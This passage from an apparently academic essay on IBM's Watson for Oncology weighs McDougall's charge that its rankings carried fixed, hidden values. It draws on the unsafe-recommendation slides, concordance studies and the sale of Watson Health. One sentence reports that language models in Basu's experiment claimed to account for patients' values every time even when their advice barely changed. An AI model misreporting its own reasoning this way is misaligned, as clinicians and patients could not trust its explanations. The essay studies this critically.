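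The right response to disagreement also depends on what the disagreement is about. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine software that recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung. The doctor would rather monitor the patient, who has bled before and is worried about the drugs. Pozzi and colleagues reject any general rule that doctors should defer to the software, overrule it or ask a colleague. Deferring might make sense if the software's estimate of the bleeding risk were better than the doctor's, but it makes much less sense if the estimates match and the disagreement is over how much risk the patient should accept.

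Di Nucci later moved partway towards McDougall's view. In their 2020 chapter, Di Nucci and colleagues keep the distinction between advice and decision but describe a continuum of uses, from giving Watson very little influence to giving it full control. They also accept that choosing disease-free survival as the criterion turns a contested goal of treatment into the default. They blame this partly on convenience, because designers tend to pick goals they can quantify, and disease-free survival is easier to measure than a good death. They attribute the choice to IBM, which is doubtful, but their argument about defaults would apply equally to a weighting that came from MSK's doctors.

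### The worry about opaque advice

At the end of his 2019 paper, Di Nucci suggests that including the patient's point of view might compromise Watson's advice by making it opaque and "not purely medical". This is hard to reconcile with his second objection, which treated the ability to include patients' values as a strength. It also assumes that a purely medical ranking was possible. In the worked example, A and B cannot be ranked without some value for w, and a value the patient has stated is easier to inspect than one set implicitly by the training.

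He has a point about software that blends everything together. If B comes first, the doctor needs to know whether that is because it works better or because the patient minds side effects, and a language model's own explanation may not be a reliable way to find out. In Basu's experiment, the models reported taking the patient's values into account every time, even when the advice had hardly changed.

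Software may also react to the wrong thing. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) gave three models 67 real cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, a weak spot in an artery that surgeons may repair or leave alone. Adding a sentence about the patient's anxiety changed only a minority of recommendations, but 18 of those changes moved away from the hospital specialists' decisions and 10 moved towards them. Moving away isn't necessarily a mistake if the patient's fears deserve some weight. However, the changes didn't reliably follow those fears. When the patient was afraid of treatment, ChatGPT stopped recommending it in four cases and started recommending it in five.

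Anxiety isn't the same as a considered preference, so this doesn't count directly against value-flexible AI. It does suggest keeping the survival and burden figures separate from the patient's weighting, so that doctor and patient can adjust the weighting and see how the ranking changes.

### Measuring the effect on patients

Most of this exchange is about how Watson might affect autonomy. In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes propose measuring that effect by value-congruence, the degree to which the treatment a patient receives matches what that patient cares about. The measure comes from research on patient decision aids, the leaflets and programs that help people choose between treatments. Debrabander and Mertes also place McDougall's value-flexible design within value-sensitive design instead of treating it as a rival, which seems right, given that she found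 her precedent there.

In the worked example, a researcher could ask patients about their w before they saw a list, then count how many with a w above 0.4 ended up with B. Comparing clinics with and without Watson this way would test whether a ranked list leads patients away from the treatment their values favor, and the researcher wouldn't need to know how Watson produced the list. Concordance, the usual measure in studies of Watson, can't test this because it counts how often the doctors' choice was among the options Watson listed as acceptable. It could reach 100% in a hospital where every patient who would have preferred B received A.

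Value-congruence works best for patients who already know what they want. If Brock is right that doctor and patient often have to work out the patient's values together, an answer given before that conversation may be a poor guide to what the patient would want after it. But the list may already have influenced an answer given afterwards.

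## The unsafe recommendations, the sale of Watson Health and their bearing on her argument

Testing whether a list of treatments suits a patient's values means assuming that the treatments are medically sound. On 25 July 2018, STAT reported that IBM had known for a year that some of Watson's recommendations were medically unsound.

### The internal slides

STAT's reporters had seen parts of two slide presentations from June and July 2017 by Andrew Norden, an oncologist who was then deputy chief health officer at IBM Watson Health. According to the slides, IBM's medical specialists and its customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" while IBM was selling the product around the world.

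Norden put much of the blame on Watson's training, which used a small number of synthetic cases and one or two doctors for each cancer. He told IBM's managers that MSK's recommendations departed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, and that some reflected an "unconventional interpretation of evidence". His example was a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab (Avastin), whose label warns that it can cause severe or fatal haemorrhage and that doctors shouldn't give it to patients with serious bleeding.

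A hospital can have good reasons to depart from a guideline, but it is hard to think of a good reason here. It isn't clear whether an MSK doctor had taught Watson to recommend the drug in such cases or whether the software had failed to take the bleeding into account.

Customers were unhappy too. A doctor at the hospital in Jupiter, Florida, told IBM that the hospital had bought Watson partly for marketing and couldn't use it for most cases. Some of IBM's developers and oncologists told Norden privately that the product was "very limited". In June 2017, the month of Norden's first presentation, the head of Watson Health, Deborah DiSanzo, told STAT that doctors would revolt if she took Watson away.

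In the slides, Norden called Watson's recommendations "often inaccurate", but STAT gave no error rate and described only one recommendation in detail, so it is hard to know how dangerous the product was. Norden also had a remedy to promote. He suggested that patient data from the company Cota could improve Watson, and he left IBM for Cota that August. Still, he was speaking to managers who could check his claims, and he had little to gain by inventing faults in his own division's product.

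### The replies

In a statement that Morris quoted, IBM objected that the report was "not an accurate or timely representation". It pointed to 11 software releases in the previous year, which had added national guidelines for several cancers. The complaint about timing is fair, since the slides were a year old. But the parts of the statement that Morris and STAT quoted did not mention the bleeding case.

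MSK said it believed the recommendation in that case was part of IBM's testing of the system and never reached a real patient, and added that the software should supplement a doctor's judgement. Testing is meant to find such errors, but finding them is less reassuring when hospitals are already using the product.

STAT noted that the documents did not mention any harm to patients. Morris wrote that no patients were harmed, but the slides can't establish that, because Norden was reviewing the product's training and not looking for injured patients. Most published studies of Watson wouldn't have revealed such harm either, since they measured how often it agreed with doctors.

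### What agreement with doctors can show

IBM used these concordance studies to sell the product. Norden told his colleagues that the studies' design made negative findings unlikely, and that a rigorous study could be "embarrassing at best". In public he was more relaxed about the lack of trials, and Scientific American quoted him asking whether anyone had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes.

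Watson's rate of agreement with doctors varied widely. In an unpublished study, doctors at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen agreed with Watson in about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it. Leif Jensen, who ran the centre that includes the hospital's oncology department, thought that Watson relied too heavily on American research. The 2026 systematic review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* gives a range of 23.2% to 95.83% across 26 studies. The top figure comes from a Chinese study and is based on only 24 patients with ovarian cancer. The same study found 11.9% agreement for 42 patients with stomach cancer, which is well below the review's minimum.

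Some of the variation comes from how researchers counted. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) had full data for 1,738 patients. The doctors' choice was in Watson's green group for 55% of them, the amber group for 29% and the red group for about 10%. Watson did not offer it for the remaining 6%. A hospital could describe this as 84% agreement if it counted amber, or 55% if it did not.

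Even high concordance could not show that Watson gave better advice than doctors. Di Nucci and colleagues explain that a system that outperforms doctors must sometimes disagree with them, and researchers then need some other way to tell who was right. In diagnosis, they can often use cases where they already know the answer. For cancer treatment there is usually no such answer, because a patient receives one treatment and nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. Randomised trials help, but they don't cover many of the decisions doctors face. High concordance can support the more modest claim that Watson is about as good as the doctors in the study and might save them time.

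Concordance can also change even when Watson's advice stays the same. In South Korea, agreement on metastatic colorectal cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after the national insurer started paying for biologic drugs. Doctors began using these drugs, while Watson's recommendations still favoured treatments without them.

A few studies measured survival, which could provide the independent evidence that concordance lacks. In one Chinese study of stomach cancer, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. According to the systematic review, however, doctors disagreed with Watson more often about patients who were already sicker, which could explain much of the difference. However well researchers adjusted for this, survival figures wouldn't show whether patients got the treatment that suited their priorities.

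Some of the disagreements between Watson and doctors came from patients' priorities. In a Chinese study of breast cancer treatment after surgery, 8.7% of the disagreements arose because the patient had refused what Watson recommended. The review *Artificial intelligence for strengthening healthcare systems in low- and middle-income countries* mentions treatments that seemed too aggressive or were inconvenient for the patient. Doctors also tended to choose gentler treatment than Watson did for older and frailer people, partly to protect their quality of life. All these cases lower the concordance rate, even if the patient got the right treatment. They give McDougall's worry some support, but not every gentler choice reflects the patient's values, because frailty also changes how well a treatment works and how much harm it does.

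### The sale, and what happened to Watson for Oncology

Song (2019) reported in June 2019 that Watson for Oncology was quickly losing popularity in South Korean hospitals. IBM sold much of the surrounding business less than three years later. On 21 January 2022, IBM and Francisco Partners, a San Francisco investment firm, announced in a joint press release that the firm would buy health care data and analytics assets from Watson Health (Francisco Partners, 2022). The companies did not disclose the price, but Ridley (2022), citing other reports, put it at more than $1 billion and noted that IBM was keeping its core Watson AI technology. According to SiliconANGLE (2022), the business reportedly had annual revenue of about $1 billion and was losing money. It became a separate company, Merative, at the end of June 2022.

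It is not clear whether the sale included Watson for Oncology. The announcement lists six sets of products, including the drug reference Micromedex and imaging software, but not Watson for Oncology. The list may be incomplete, since the announcement says only that the assets "include" these products. The 2026 paper *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the oncology system as "eventually absorbed" when IBM sold the business, but the announcement doesn't confirm this.

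The date of withdrawal is also uncertain. Duwe, Mercier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and perspectives in use of artificial intelligence to support treatment recommendations*, write that IBM discontinued the programme on 7 January 2022, two weeks before it announced the sale, but they give no source for the date. If they are right, Francisco Partners probably never acquired a working Watson for Oncology. No good source settles either question.

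MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked with IBM to build its own Watson cancer adviser, a project that IBM said was separate from Watson for Oncology, as Scientific American reported. The hospital spent more than three years and $60 million before cancelling the partnership in February 2017, amid internal allegations of overspending and mismanagement. The project's collapse is evidence that IBM struggled to make Watson work in hospitals, but it has no bearing on how MSK's doctors graded treatments.

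The end of Watson for Oncology isn't evidence for McDougall's argument either. Duwe and colleagues blame its failure on trouble extracting data from medical records, poor acceptance outside MSK's setting and its inability to justify its recommendations. Hospitals also complained about cost and about drugs their patients couldn't get. Those are reasons for a hospital or a doctor to be dissatisfied. Patients did not buy the product, and many would never have known that its ranking reflected someone else's priorities. It could therefore have sold very well with values that were wrong for them, so commercial success would not have refuted her argument.

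### An error that no patient's values would excuse

McDougall's argument concerns treatments that are better in one respect and worse in another, so the bleeding case does not support it. Bevacizumab was dangerous for this man whether he wanted the longest possible life or the most comfortable one, and almost any patient would reject it on learning of the risk. Watson needed to give more accurate advice, and value-flexibility would not have helped.

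It could even have hidden the problem. In the earlier worked example, a patient who cared little about the burden of treatment scored A at 58 and B at 53.5. Suppose this patient is bleeding and A's true survival figure for him is 30, not 60. Software that missed the bleeding would still rank A first, although A's correct score is 28. He would have stated his values accurately and received a bad recommendation that appeared tailored to him.

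McDougall largely assumes that Watson's advice is medically sound, which makes values look like the main problem left to fix. The slides suggest that accuracy needed attention first, or at least at the same time.

The unsafe recommendations and the sale of Watson Health don't make the problem McDougall identified less real. IBM's reviewers could recognise the bevacizumab error by comparing the patient's record with the drug's label. No such comparison would reveal that a sound treatment was ranked wrongly for a particular patient, because nothing in Watson's form recorded what the patient wanted. MSK's defence that the software only supplements a doctor's judgement is also stronger for unsafe recommendations than for wrong rankings. An oncologist should notice a dangerous drug without asking the patient anything, but has to ask about the patient's priorities to notice a wrong ranking.

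### A few doctors know best

The slides support McDougall's argument more where they describe the few doctors whose judgement Watson reproduced. The lists reflected those doctors' view of how much benefit justifies how much harm, and that view stayed the same for every patient, which supports her charge that the values were fixed.

The charge that they were hidden is also largely right. IBM advertised MSK's role, and one of the hospital's trainers spoke openly about its bias, but not everyone who used the product knew this. According to Scientific American, Jupiter's medical director of thoracic oncology said the hospital described Watson to patients as a "worldwide consultation". The chief executive of Hackensack Meridian Health thought it drew on how doctors around the world treated colon cancer. Nigam Shah of Stanford told STAT that customers believed they were getting the consensus of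 all of MSK when they were getting that of a small group within it.

The same evidence weakens her claim that the value behind the ranking was lifespan, since a doctor's preference can rest on many things besides survival. The claim is more accurate as a description of how people read the list. Uhn Lee, the South Korean doctor who described the survival rates on Watson's display, said it would be humiliating for senior doctors to keep pushing a different treatment once those rates were shown. Displaying survival rates can make survival seem to be the reason for a ranking that the MSK doctors arrived at in some other way.

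Lee's hospital, however, is a partial counterexample to McDougall's fear of paternalism. Patients there sat in the room with five doctors and Watson's display, and received a packet of possible treatments and articles that they could use to disagree with the doctors. Lee considered this one of the most important changes Watson had brought. This is the opinion of someone who ran the programme, but it suggests that a finished list can give patients a basis for disagreeing with their doctors, at least where doctors had previously just told them the options.

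"Computer knows best" therefore looks more like "a few doctors know best". That makes the problem less new than McDougall's title implies, and it gives some support to Di Nucci's reply that human doctors already rank options for their patients. But the doctors who trained Watson never met the patients. A woman who tells her own oncologist that she dreads side effects may get a different recommendation. The MSK trainers had made their recommendations before she arrived, and the software delivered them to hospitals on five continents.

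Watson's advice may need adjusting for patients in another country, even before doctors consider how individuals differ. Jeng-Fong Chiou of the Taipei Cancer Center said that his patients often received lower doses than Americans to limit side effects, so his oncologists would have to adjust Watson's recommendations. The lower doses might reflect biology as well as a different view of which side effects are tolerable. Local doctors had to make these adjustments, and nobody at the Mongolian hospital, which had no cancer specialists, was well placed to do so.

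Norden proposed two ways to improve the system. IBM could add training cases, with statisticians advising on the minimum number, or it could base Watson's advice on standard guidelines adapted to each country and have MSK mark its own approaches separately. The second would have shown users which advice reflected MSK's judgement, but a patient's priorities still would not have changed the list. STAT could not determine whether IBM adopted either proposal.

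### One version of one product

Di Nucci warned in 2019 that a general argument about medical AI should not rest on one version of one company's product. The product's later history supports him on the facts. IBM released 11 versions in a year, so a description based on a demonstration could be out of date before a journal printed it. The product is now apparently gone, so its behaviour provides little evidence about the software hospitals use today.

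His warning weakens the argument itself less. McDougall argues that a ranking needs a standard of better and worse. Her reasoning applies to any product that ranks treatments with real trade-offs, and would apply even if IBM had never built Watson. She needs the example to show that a company would sell a system with a fixed standard and no place for the patient's own. By both her account and STAT's, Watson for Oncology was such a system. The example can't establish the further claim that medical AI tends to favour a long life, which would need evidence from many products.

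Because McDougall relied on IBM's marketing, she was inaccurate about how Watson ordered its list of treatments. She probably mistook a survival statistic on the screen for the ranking rule. The bladder cancer session in the 2017 press investigation would have been a better example.

Her reliance on the marketing also made her remedy look easier than it was. If Watson had sorted treatments by a survival figure, a designer could have added figures for side effects and let each patient decide how much they counted. But an MSK doctor who graded a treatment green had already weighed its benefits against its harms, and the grade doesn't show how. To make Watson value-flexible, so that a patient's own weighting could change the order, IBM would have had to ask the doctors to estimate the benefits and harms separately for each case.
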